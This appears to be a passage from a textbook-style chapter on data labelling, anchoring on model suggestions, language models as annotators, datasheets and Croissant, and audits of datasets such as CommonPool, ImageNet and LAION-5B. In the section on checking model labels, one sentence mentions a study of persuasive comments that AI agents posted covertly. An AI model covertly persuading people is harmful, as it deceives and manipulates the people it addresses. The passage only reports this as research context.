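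They would rather preserve disagreement, ask people for their reasons, and let them discuss difficult cases. They cite a study of posts from a conflict zone in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71%, and argue that only discussion among local experts could resolve it. Participants in the feminicide workshops took a similar approach when they negotiated a "tactical consensus".

The review is good evidence that researchers have raised these problems repeatedly and in many settings, but weaker evidence of how common the problems are. Three researchers grouped the papers by theme and did not estimate how often majority voting changes a result or harms a group. More than half of the papers (187) came from two conferences on how people use computers, and only 18 came from NeurIPS, whose papers had to pass a stricter filter. Agreement coefficients describe how consistent a set of labels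 is. They do harm when a team treats a high value as the goal, so the claim that the coefficients themselves are biased towards consensus is misplaced.

Some disagreements have a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Reporting rules determine which figure is correct. The figure suggested for BlackBerry's table was correct, but only 21% of people recognised this, because it depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. A majority vote would have recorded the wrong answer, and a label distribution would have kept the wrong answers alongside the right ones, so the project needed someone who knew the rule.

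A single standard also lets researchers compare drugs, which is why clinical trials grade side effects on a shared scale. If each hospital defined "severe" differently, a drug could look more dangerous at one hospital only because of its definition. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a physician and a research coordinator prepared such labels. The two labelled small batches of medical notes separately, discussed every discrepancy, and revised the guidelines until their agreement passed 0.70. A senior cancer doctor reviewed the cases they could not settle.

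When an accessibility code sets a maximum height for a curb lip, the city should apply that limit rather than let annotators vote on whether a higher lip is acceptable. Wheelchair users may have good reasons to think the limit is too high, but they need a way to change the rule, and labelling photographs doesn't give them one. For safety, the city could also send any photograph with even one "blocked" label to an expert, since one annotator may have seen a step that the others missed.

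### When people check a model's labels

Munir and colleagues also worry about a newer practice in which a language model writes the labels and people only verify them. They fear that people will accept any plausible suggestion, so the dataset will contain the model's labels while the project team still claims human oversight. Psychologists call this tendency anchoring, and recent experiments have measured it.

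Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from group conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw labels suggested by the model GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

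Without suggestions, annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. Annotators applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. A researcher using the labels made with suggestions would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated. Suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, though annotators who saw them also had an extra question to answer.

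The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of the model's labels that were right with the proportion of the right labels it found. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Because the task was interpretive, the experiment cannot show that the assisted labels were worse, only that they were no longer independent of the model. *How Far Did They Go?* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2026), a study of persuasive comments that AI agents had posted covertly, has a similar problem. For one set of labels, it measured agreement between the model and each annotator's corrections of the model's own output.

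When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure whether people catch mistakes. Beck and colleagues planted errors in emissions figures that they presented as the work of an AI system. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI a week earlier caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Everyone saw the supposed AI figures, so the study cannot show how many errors people would have made without them.

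Expertise only partly protects annotators from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

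AI assistance can also help annotators. In a randomised trial by Gallifant and colleagues, 17 clinical research staff looked for side effects of cancer treatment in medical notes, with AI help for half of the notes. The typical time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242. The agreement coefficient for the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. But the proportion of correct severity grades rose only from 76.3% to 80.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Staff became clearly more accurate at recording whether the doctor blamed the treatment, from 84.1% to 93.3%. The researchers suspect that agreement rose so much because people were anchoring on the same suggestions. Judging by the agreement coefficient alone would greatly overestimate the improvement.

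Several recent projects try to limit anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own judgement, so they can still use the labels to catch things they missed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) gives reviewers two conflicting outputs, so they have to choose between them instead of clicking "accept". In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a judge compares a person's label with a model's without knowing which is which. These are sensible precautions, but showing two outputs could still anchor reviewers if both are wrong.

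A project can measure how often its annotators accept wrong suggestions by planting some. This is still unusual, even in medicine. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system in which doctors always start from AI labels when marking damage in pictures of the retina, and acknowledges that nobody has yet studied how often they confirm a wrong one.

### Language models as annotators

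Some projects skip the human check for most of their data. Hakimi and colleagues trained four models to detect hostility to immigrants, once on 3,800 human labels that cost $316 and once on 24,774 labels from the language model GPT-5.2 that cost about $28. They tested the models on comments that several people had labelled. Three of the four did better with the GPT-5.2 labels. For one of these, F1 averaged over the two categories was 0.771, compared with 0.726 with human labels. Even when the two sets were the same size, the GPT-5.2 labels worked about as well as the human ones or better.

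This is strong evidence that a language model can supply useful training labels for such a task, but the comparison slightly favoured the model. Only one person had labelled each comment in the human training set, so those labels included mistakes that a second annotator might have caught. The result also depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the human annotators. When asked a single question, it often labelled a comment hostile merely because it was negative and mentioned immigration.

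On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 still used the "hostile" label 49 percentage points more often than people did. Models trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made 11% to 30% of their errors with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for models trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviews only the cases where the model is unsure would therefore miss more mistakes.

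Adding more language models may not help. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working system that combines one model with up to two people. Its developers decided against using several models because a second or third usually gave the same label as the first. The Dawid–Skene formula treats annotators' errors as independent, so if three such models made the same mistake, it would assign near certainty to the wrong label.

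*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) recommends comparing a model with at least three annotators on 50 to 100 examples before the model replaces a person. This test can only show that the model is a fair substitute for people like those annotators. Hakimi and colleagues tested everything against the judgements of six people, all living in Germany and most of them White, so their results do not show whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the immigrants the comments were about.

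The city could let a model label most of its training photographs and spend the savings on having wheelchair users label the whole test set, not just a few hundred photographs. The wheelchair users should not see the model's answers, because otherwise the city would partly be testing the model against its own answers.

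## Documenting a dataset

Suppose a second city wants to reuse the first city's 10,000 labelled photographs. Its engineers can't tell from the files that the camera van drove only in summer, or that annotators had no way to record "passable with help". Somebody has to write this down, preferably while the people who know it still work there. Rachel, the oceanographer whose results jumped because a ship's crew had adjusted an instrument, had to find someone who had been on board to explain the change.

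### The seven parts of a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known template, a seven-part list of questions for a dataset's creators. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The last column of the table gives invented entries for the sidewalk dataset.

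| Part | What the creators explain | When they answer | Sidewalk dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid | Before collection | To plan routes for wheelchair users |
| Composition | What each example is, what is missing, and which groups of people appear | After collection | 10,000 photographs, none from streets closed to vehicles |
| Collection | How and when they got the data, what they paid the people who did the work, and whether the people in the data consented | After collection | A camera on a van roof, May to September |
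| Preprocessing and labelling | How they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the originals | After this work | Three labels per photograph, all kept |
| Uses | What the dataset is suitable and unsuitable for | Before release | Not for checking compliance with the accessibility code |
| Distribution | Who can have the dataset, and under what licence | Before release | Public, with faces blurred |
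| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, answers questions and looks after old versions | Before release, then at each update | A named person in the transport department |

Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while the answers can still change the plan. For example, if nobody knows how the people in the photographs will learn about the project, the city can easily fix that before the van sets out. Creators can also adapt the questions or skip any that don't apply. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so readers still have to check the parts that matter to them.

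The questions are worded to discourage one-word answers, but people can still give them. One question is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset. The city could write "No", or it could write: "Do not use this dataset to plan winter routes, since no photograph shows snow or ice. Parked cars hide the curb in about 600 photographs. Annotators labelled these 'passable' unless they could see an obstacle." With the longer answer, the second city can decide to drop those photographs or to send its own van out in January. Its engineers can also check the claims by opening some of the files.

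### Data statements and Croissant

Datasheets are for any kind of data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement specifically for language datasets. According to Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), it includes details such as who the speakers are and which variety of a language they use, so that readers can judge how far results will generalise. It also describes the annotators. For the Chicago tweets about aggression and loss, a data statement would record whether social work students or people who knew the neighbourhood had labelled them, because the choice of annotators made a large difference to the labels for aggression.

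Croissant is a machine-readable format that puts each fact about a dataset in a field with a fixed name, whereas a datasheet answers a set of questions in prose. The sidewalk dataset's file would have the number 3 in a field called "annotationsPerItem", so a program could search thousands of datasets for those with at least three labels per example. According to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), the current version has 30 fields. Ten hold basic facts such as the name, creator and licence. The other 20 are "responsible AI" fields, which cover much of what a datasheet does, including annotators' demographics, known biases and plans for maintenance. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large sites for sharing datasets, support the format.

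A fixed field makes information easier to find, but it doesn't make dataset creators think harder about what to enter. They can write "none known" in a field for biases as quickly as they can answer "No" to a question in a datasheet.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

Karen Boyd's dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), is the most direct test of whether datasheets help their readers. Its 23 participants worked with machine learning or were learning to. Eight were students, and the average experience was three and a half years.

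Each participant received a project description and a folder of photographs, and had about 25 minutes to think aloud while planning whether and how to use the photographs. Boyd told participants the study was about how people work with unfamiliar data, and did not mention ethics. The project was for a chain of jewellery stores that wanted hidden cameras at eye level. The cameras would first detect faces, then help the stores recognise repeat thieves, and one day perhaps identify suspicious behaviour. The folder held 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had picked so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

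Boyd randomly chose 11 of the 23 participants to receive a datasheet as well, and 10 of them opened it. After the task, Boyd interviewed everyone, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when participants first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
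| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Seven of 11 is 64%, and four of 12 is 33%. The groups were small, so this apparently large effect could be due to chance. Boyd did not report a significance test, but the counts are enough for Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test assumes that the datasheet made no difference, so that the same 11 people would have spoken up whichever group they were in, and calculates how often chance alone would split them so unevenly.

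There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 people out of 23. In 203,413 of them, the datasheet group contains seven or more of the people who spoke up:

203,413 / 1,352,078 = 0.150

A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely as the one Boyd got. Here that means three or fewer of the people who spoke up:

94,513 / 1,352,078 = 0.070

The total is p = 0.22. If datasheets had no effect, a result at least this unusual would occur in more than one in five experiments, so this one is suggestive at best. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need about 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

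The more persuasive evidence is what people were looking at when they first raised an issue. Four of the seven who did so in the datasheet group were reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the project description, as were all four in the group without a datasheet. The datasheet group's lead therefore came entirely from people who were reading the datasheet, though some of them might have raised an issue later without it.

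The datasheet, which Boyd wrote, also made problems easier to notice than they would usually be, because its section on uses warned that the dataset might not be representative in skin colour, age and gender. Anyone who repeated this warning would have counted as noticing a problem. However, the two participants who first raised bias while reading did so at earlier passages, about where the images came from and how the creators had chosen them. The other two raised privacy after reading that people in the photographs might not have agreed to have them published.

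One of those earlier passages contained a false reassurance that someone had checked the sample for "basic demographic representativeness". The participant who highlighted this phrase doubted it and went on to talk about image processing and skin tones, but a more trusting reader might have been reassured.

The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, and Boyd acknowledges that race and policing may have been on people's minds. This applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them, but engineers might notice fewer issues at another time. Boyd also judged what counted as raising an issue from recordings of participants' screens, and so would have known who had a datasheet. In the dissertation's abstract, Boyd writes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues "earlier", but Boyd found the moment of noticing too ambiguous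 to time, so this can only mean that more of them raised an issue before the interview.

Participants also did not always act on the problems they noticed. Many worried about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. When Boyd asked everyone how they would deal with the shortage of women and darker skin tones, many wanted to collect more photographs. Two thought of artificially darkening the pictures of light-skinned people. One dropped the idea because facial features differ too, while the other looked for a way to automate it. Four participants suggested finding a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. The one who considered stopping the project did not have a datasheet. None of the participants had to persuade a manager or a client.

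Asking people directly may work nearly as well as giving them a datasheet. By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had named at least one issue, and more than half had done so before being asked directly. A manager could ask the same questions with almost no effort. Boyd suspects people would learn to answer "no" if they were asked at every meeting, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

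### What practitioners write

Boyd's participants had a complete datasheet to read, while Heger and colleagues studied the people who would have to write one. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 practitioners on four teams at a large technology company. They then asked each practitioner to fill in a 15-page form about a dataset they had recently worked with, using all 51 questions from a later version of the datasheet template. Afterwards, they interviewed the practitioners again.

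Heger and colleagues analysed 11 datasheets and found only one with consistently detailed answers. Many participants read the first part of a question and ignored the rest. When asked whether the examples had labels and, if so, what they were, one participant replied, "Yes the comments are labeled." Another wrote just "Yes" to the question of whether and how the team would support old versions of the dataset. Five gave some form of "no" to the question about tasks the dataset was unsuitable for.

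Lack of time explained some of this. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," said one data scientist, whose job was to ship products. But the person who wrote the detailed datasheet estimated that the answers had taken only an hour or two, and others spent up to three hours on the whole exercise. A bigger obstacle was that no single person knew everything. People who trained models often couldn't say how their data had reached them, and those who gathered the data didn't know how others would process them. Participants who didn't know an answer usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked a colleague, to confirm a single answer.

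Participants also thought mainly about their own needs. They wanted to know whether the company had approved a dataset for a given purpose, and seldom asked whether using it was a good idea. Most didn't see how the questions related to preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. One objected to speculating about a dataset's effects on people, because "any data, you could abuse".

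The teams did see practical benefits in documentation. One already kept its own short datasheets because it had once been unable to use a very useful dataset whose source nobody had recorded. A data scientist on another team hoped documentation would mean fewer interruptions, although colleagues tended to glance at the team's existing pages and then book a meeting anyway. A few people said the questions had made them think.

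Heger and colleagues insist that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets, and the conditions were unfavourable to datasheets. Participants answered all the questions at once, after the dataset existed, and for researchers rather than a colleague who needed the information. Ten of them chose datasets that grow continuously, although the template was for datasets that rarely change. One participant could answer the question about the collection period only by saying that it began when the company was founded. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped to create datasheets, so they had no reason to make datasheets look bad.

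The two studies suggest that a good datasheet may help its readers, but that people will seldom write one if they are given the form without time, guidance or a reason to care. A team would probably get better answers by giving each section of the form to the person who did the work it covers. It could also have an outsider try to use the dataset with only the datasheet as a guide, then add the answers to any questions the outsider had to ask.

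### What published datasets document

Researchers who publish a dataset have more reason to document it, because reviewers and strangers will read what they write. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues tried to grade this documentation in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024). Following Jo and Gebru's suggestion to learn from archivists, they drew up a rubric with 19 dimensions in five groups: the dataset's scope, ethics and reflection, the stages of making it, the quality of the data, and how easily others can find and reuse it. Each dimension has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all.

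They tried the rubric on 25 datasets from the NeurIPS conference. Six had no datasheet or similar document. Some creators of the other 19 had altered the standard template in ways that left out essential details, and some had made statements that nobody outside the project could verify.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on each dataset ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Some disagreements were about what words meant. Archivists call a record reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, while engineers call a system reliable if it keeps working. One rater therefore gave full marks for reliability to a dataset with a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, while another gave none. On ethics, three raters each gave the same dataset a different grade for excellence, covering all three possible grades, because they expected different things from a paragraph about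 possible negative effects.

As Bhardwaj and colleagues revised the rubric, the share of ratings in dispute fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last round. They say they can't tell how much of this came from the rubric's better wording and how much from practice. The raters also read one another's comments and changed some of their ratings, which would reduce disagreement whatever the wording. A conference reviewer who had no training and only one evening for the task would probably do no better than the raters did at first.

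Arda and colleagues ran a simpler check of whether papers contain the information at all. They looked at 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular ones. A language model filled in the 30 Croissant fields for every paper, and at least three people checked each answer for 102 of the papers. Nobody checked the answers for the other 500. On average, a paper covered 19.2 of the 30 fields. The table shows how many papers covered each of some of these fields.

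| Field | 102 checked papers | 500 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Plan for maintenance | 51% | 35% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Period of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

Nearly every paper included intended uses and limitations, but about three-quarters left out when the creators collected the data, although this takes only one line to record. The low figure for licences is misleading because the count covered only papers, and many creators put the licence on the download page. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the human checkers filled some gaps the model had left. A field counts as covered even if the entry is vague, so the 95% for limitations may include many answers like those Heger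 and colleagues collected.

The figures probably overstate how well datasets are documented across the field, because the papers mostly describe widely downloaded datasets. Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, and many of their creators never write a paper.

### Conference rules and automatic documentation

Conferences have begun to make documentation compulsory, and they have the power to do so because researchers need to publish. According to Arda and colleagues, NeurIPS requires every dataset submitted in 2026 to come with a Croissant file that includes the responsible AI fields. The rule also creates work. In surveys conducted after papers were accepted for the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported trouble with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data and producing the Croissant file. European Union law separately requires companies that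 develop general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

A rule like this ensures that a file exists, and software can check the file's format, but it is much harder to check whether the entries are true or useful. In Arda and colleagues' tests of language models, fewer than 1% of the files broke the format's rules, but many entries were wrong or incomplete.

Letting a language model fill in the fields from the paper could save work. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. The best, a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole paper, scored 0.709 out of 1. Systems that divided the job into several steps did worse because they left more fields empty when the answer was in the paper. Most systems did worse on the longer responsible AI fields than on the basic facts. The tests did not include the strongest models available by October 2026,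 when the study appeared, so current systems can probably do better.

Arda and colleagues want people to check and correct the drafts, but checking has the weakness described in the previous section. The "correct" answers in their test began as drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To see how much this mattered, they had people repeat the checking for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Scored against the new answers, GPT-5.4's result on these papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The ranking of the other systems hardly changed, so the test is still useful for comparing them. But the final answers depended heavily on which model wrote the first draft, even though at least three people had checked each one. A busy author checking a draft alone is unlikely to be less influenced by it.

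Automation also conflicts with one of the original reasons for datasheets. Gebru and colleagues wrote that creating one was "not intended to be automated", because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices and change them if necessary. But many of the practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted as much automation as possible. The researchers' compromise was to automate simple tasks, such as extracting basic facts or flagging outdated documents, and to leave the judgements to people.

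That compromise seems right, though the case for reflection also lacks evidence. None of these studies compared datasets whose creators wrote datasheets with those whose creators didn't, so nobody knows whether answering the questions leads to better data. The answers in Heger and colleagues' study suggest that people can fill in a form by hand without reflecting much. If a creator has thought carefully about a dataset's limitations and described them in a paper, nothing is lost when a model copies that description into a Croissant file. If the model writes the description itself, the creator may never think about the limitations. And by the time a model reads a finished paper, it is too late for reflection to change how the creators collect the data.

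Arda and colleagues argue that writing documentation by hand can't keep up with the more than 32,000 new datasets added to Hugging Face each month. But each dataset has a creator who could describe it in a few hours, so the main obstacle is unwillingness. The case for using a model is stronger for old datasets whose creators have moved on, since it can gather what they left in papers and code. It can't recover what nobody wrote down, and in the 102 papers checked, 36% of the responsible AI entries had no answer to extract.

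Those gaps could be useful earlier. The city could run such a tool on its project plan before it sends out the van, and treat every empty field as a question for the team. If the field for missing data is empty, the team still has time to decide how to label a curb hidden behind a parked car.

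## Auditing a dataset already in use

Suppose the first city published its sidewalk photographs three years ago, and a dozen companies now train navigation software on them. A resident discovers that one picture shows their front steps, with a relative in a wheelchair at the bottom. According to the datasheet, the city blurred every face. Somebody has to open the files to find out whether it did and what else the dataset contains.

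This is the start of a dataset audit, a systematic examination of an existing dataset's contents, origins or effects. The city could run one itself, but outsiders have done some of the best-known audits, in one case a decade after the dataset's release.

### Six steps from origin to decision

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) lists questions to ask about a dataset's origins, use and upkeep. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposes a longer historical investigation called a genealogy, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for tracing how a practice took shape and came to seem natural. The investigation would examine how a dataset's creators explained their decisions, what circumstances shaped those decisions, how the dataset became a standard that other researchers rely on, and how people in laboratories handle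 data today. Its methods are reading the papers, interviewing the people who did the work, and observing researchers in practice.

An auditor can combine the two approaches in six steps:

1. Trace the origin. Find out who made the dataset, who paid for it and whether the people in it agreed. Check whether it includes older datasets, since their faults come with them.
2. Read the category scheme. The list of labels is usually far shorter than the dataset, so one person can read all of it.
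3. Inspect a random sample, then search for particular faults. Paullada and colleagues point out that people found some of the most disturbing content in datasets by going through it by hand.
4. Measure who and what is present. ImageNet's maintainers ran face detection software on 1,431,093 images and had people check the results. They found 562,626 faces, although nearly all the categories were objects or animals.
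5. Trace later uses, including models and other datasets that people have built from this one.
6. Decide whether to repair the dataset, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

An auditor can use a dataset's history to find other datasets that may have the same fault. Someone who samples ImageNet might find an insulting label, and could then learn from the dataset's history that the label came from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into a hierarchy. Any other dataset that took its categories from WordNet may have the same fault, as Tiny Images did. Denton and colleagues' 2020 paper is only a plan for such research, though some of them later applied the method to ImageNet in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021).

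### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor inspects 3,000 random items and finds no faults. The dataset may still contain some. If *p* is the proportion of faulty items, the chance that all 3,000 are fine is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If more than about 0.1% of the items were faulty, a sample this clean would occur less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of items inspected gives this limit approximately. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10 faulty photographs among the city's 10,000, but a million faulty items in a dataset of a billion.

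Looking at 3,000 pictures for five seconds each takes about four hours. To lower the bound to 1,000 faults in a billion, the auditor would have to look at three million pictures without finding a fault, which would take about two years of full-time work. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who misses half of them and finds none in 3,000 pictures can rule out only fault rates above 0.2%.

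Searching for a particular fault is much faster. An auditor can search the captions for "passport" and open the matches. This can prove that the dataset contains passports, but it can't show how many there are unless the auditor searches a random sample.

### Résumés and passports in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its makers extracted from Common Crawl's copies of the web. CommonPool and related datasets have had more than 2.2 million downloads. People download a table of captions and links, along with a program that fetches the images.

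In April 2025, the researchers ran this program on a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million images. Just over a fifth of the links failed. Software then read any text inside the remaining images and flagged anything in the text or captions that resembled personal information. Many flags were wrong because the software mistook random digits for account numbers. The researchers therefore counted only what they had checked themselves. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One picture showed a child in hospital, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

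The auditors looked most closely at résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 possible ones, and 3,634 of them could be downloaded. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, the auditors had 805. They then searched for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a university, with a public profile or news article.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés found in it correspond to about 168,000 in total. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues put the number between 136,000 and 200,000. The higher figure is probably still too low, because the search relied on English keywords and left out people without a public profile. If all 805 documents belonged to real people, the total would be about 800,000. These figures count images, and some résumés appeared on several websites, so the same résumé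 may be counted more than once.

CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people's privacy. By default, the download program blurs faces that detection software has found, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software misses real faces in at least 100 million images. Users can also switch the blurring off, and anyone can use the blurring coordinates to locate faces. The datasheet warned that sensitive data were "highly likely", so the makers knew about the problem when they released the dataset.

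Taking a picture down doesn't fully remove it either. The website had refused access for 19% of the links that failed, but the captions were still in the table. A social security number in the sample came from a military document that somebody, apparently its owner, had posted on social media. CommonPool's copy was on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

### ImageNet's categories for people

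The full version of ImageNet had 2,832 categories for people. In *Excavating AI*, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen describe a picture of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Their website ImageNet Roulette, which applied these categories to visitors' photographs, attracted wide attention in September 2019.

ImageNet's maintainers had been examining the categories too. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 graduate students read all 2,832 categories and flagged 1,593 that might cause offence, which covered 600,040 images. Of the flagged categories, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 only in some, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). The maintainers then considered whether a photograph could show what each remaining category described. A photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist, for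 example. Only 158 categories passed both tests.

Paullada and colleagues present the removal as a response to Crawford and Paglen. But ImageNet's maintainers said in 2019 that they had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January and submitted their findings for review in August, before most of the publicity. This timing suggests outside criticism wasn't the only cause, though it may have hurried them.

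The repaired dataset did not come out until March 2021, when ImageNet (2021) announced a version without about 2,700 of the categories. The smaller set of 1,000 categories, which most research uses, did not change. It has only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Few models seem to have been trained on the repaired version. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) checked 65 models in a popular software library. One was trained on the repaired version and 24 on the full 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers. Many of the 65 were older than the repair, so it is fairer to count only the 20 trained since then, and some of those may have needed only the 1,000-category set. They also found that many offensive images and categories remained after the repair.

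### Withdrawing Tiny Images and cleaning LAION-5B

Tiny Images also took its categories from WordNet, but its creators withdrew it. It contained 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, which a program had collected for more than 50,000 nouns. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), more than 1,700 papers had cited it. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels. Further checks found pornographic pictures of people who had not consented to them.

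VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the auditors had suggested reviewing the labels, as ImageNet's maintainers had done. That review would have removed the slurs, but not degrading pictures filed under ordinary nouns. The creators argued that nobody could find every such picture, so they took the whole dataset down. The sampling calculation supports their argument, since even if a sample of 3,000 had contained no faults, the full dataset could still have contained 80,000. The pictures are also so small that a reviewer can easily misread them.

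LAION-5B is a collection of about five billion links and captions. Its makers took it down in December 2023, after an audit found links to images of child sexual abuse. Because such images are illegal, the makers could hardly leave the dataset online while they discussed what to do. In August 2024 they released a new version that removed only the links that had been detected. By then, companies had used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen, and removing a link from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from the image.

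Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, because both came from Common Crawl. When auditors find a serious fault in one dataset, somebody should therefore check others from the same source.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in circulation

People may keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened to two datasets that their creators had taken down in 2019: DukeMTMC, surveillance footage from Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset from Microsoft. The researchers searched for remaining copies and read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives.

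| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available from two archives | No copies found |
| Derived datasets that still offered the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online code collections offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the sampled papers were typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in papers published in 2020. Some of these researchers had probably begun their work before the datasets were withdrawn. But the figures leave out companies' unpublished uses and uses of derived datasets that Peng and colleagues could not find. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after its removal.

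DukeMTMC had the higher count even though the original had disappeared, because people were mostly using derived versions. Of the 41 derived datasets and types of model that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new application that raised ethical concerns. One dataset added masks to photographs from an older dataset so that researchers could work on recognising people who cover their faces.

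Neither withdrawal came with a clear explanation. Microsoft told a journalist that "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's web page stopped working, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a technical fault. One of the dataset's creators apologised and acknowledged breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The page with MS-Celeb-1M's licence also disappeared. The licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 code repositories containing models trained on the data kept that restriction.

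Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022. However, the study relied on web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss any project that didn't mention it.

A withdrawal notice should stay online after the data are removed. Ciston recommends that it give the reasons, a timetable, plans for limiting any harm, and a way for current users to appeal. It should also specify who can still get access, and include a request that researchers confirm in future papers that they haven't used the dataset. Peng and colleagues want conferences to check this, which would help enforce the notice.

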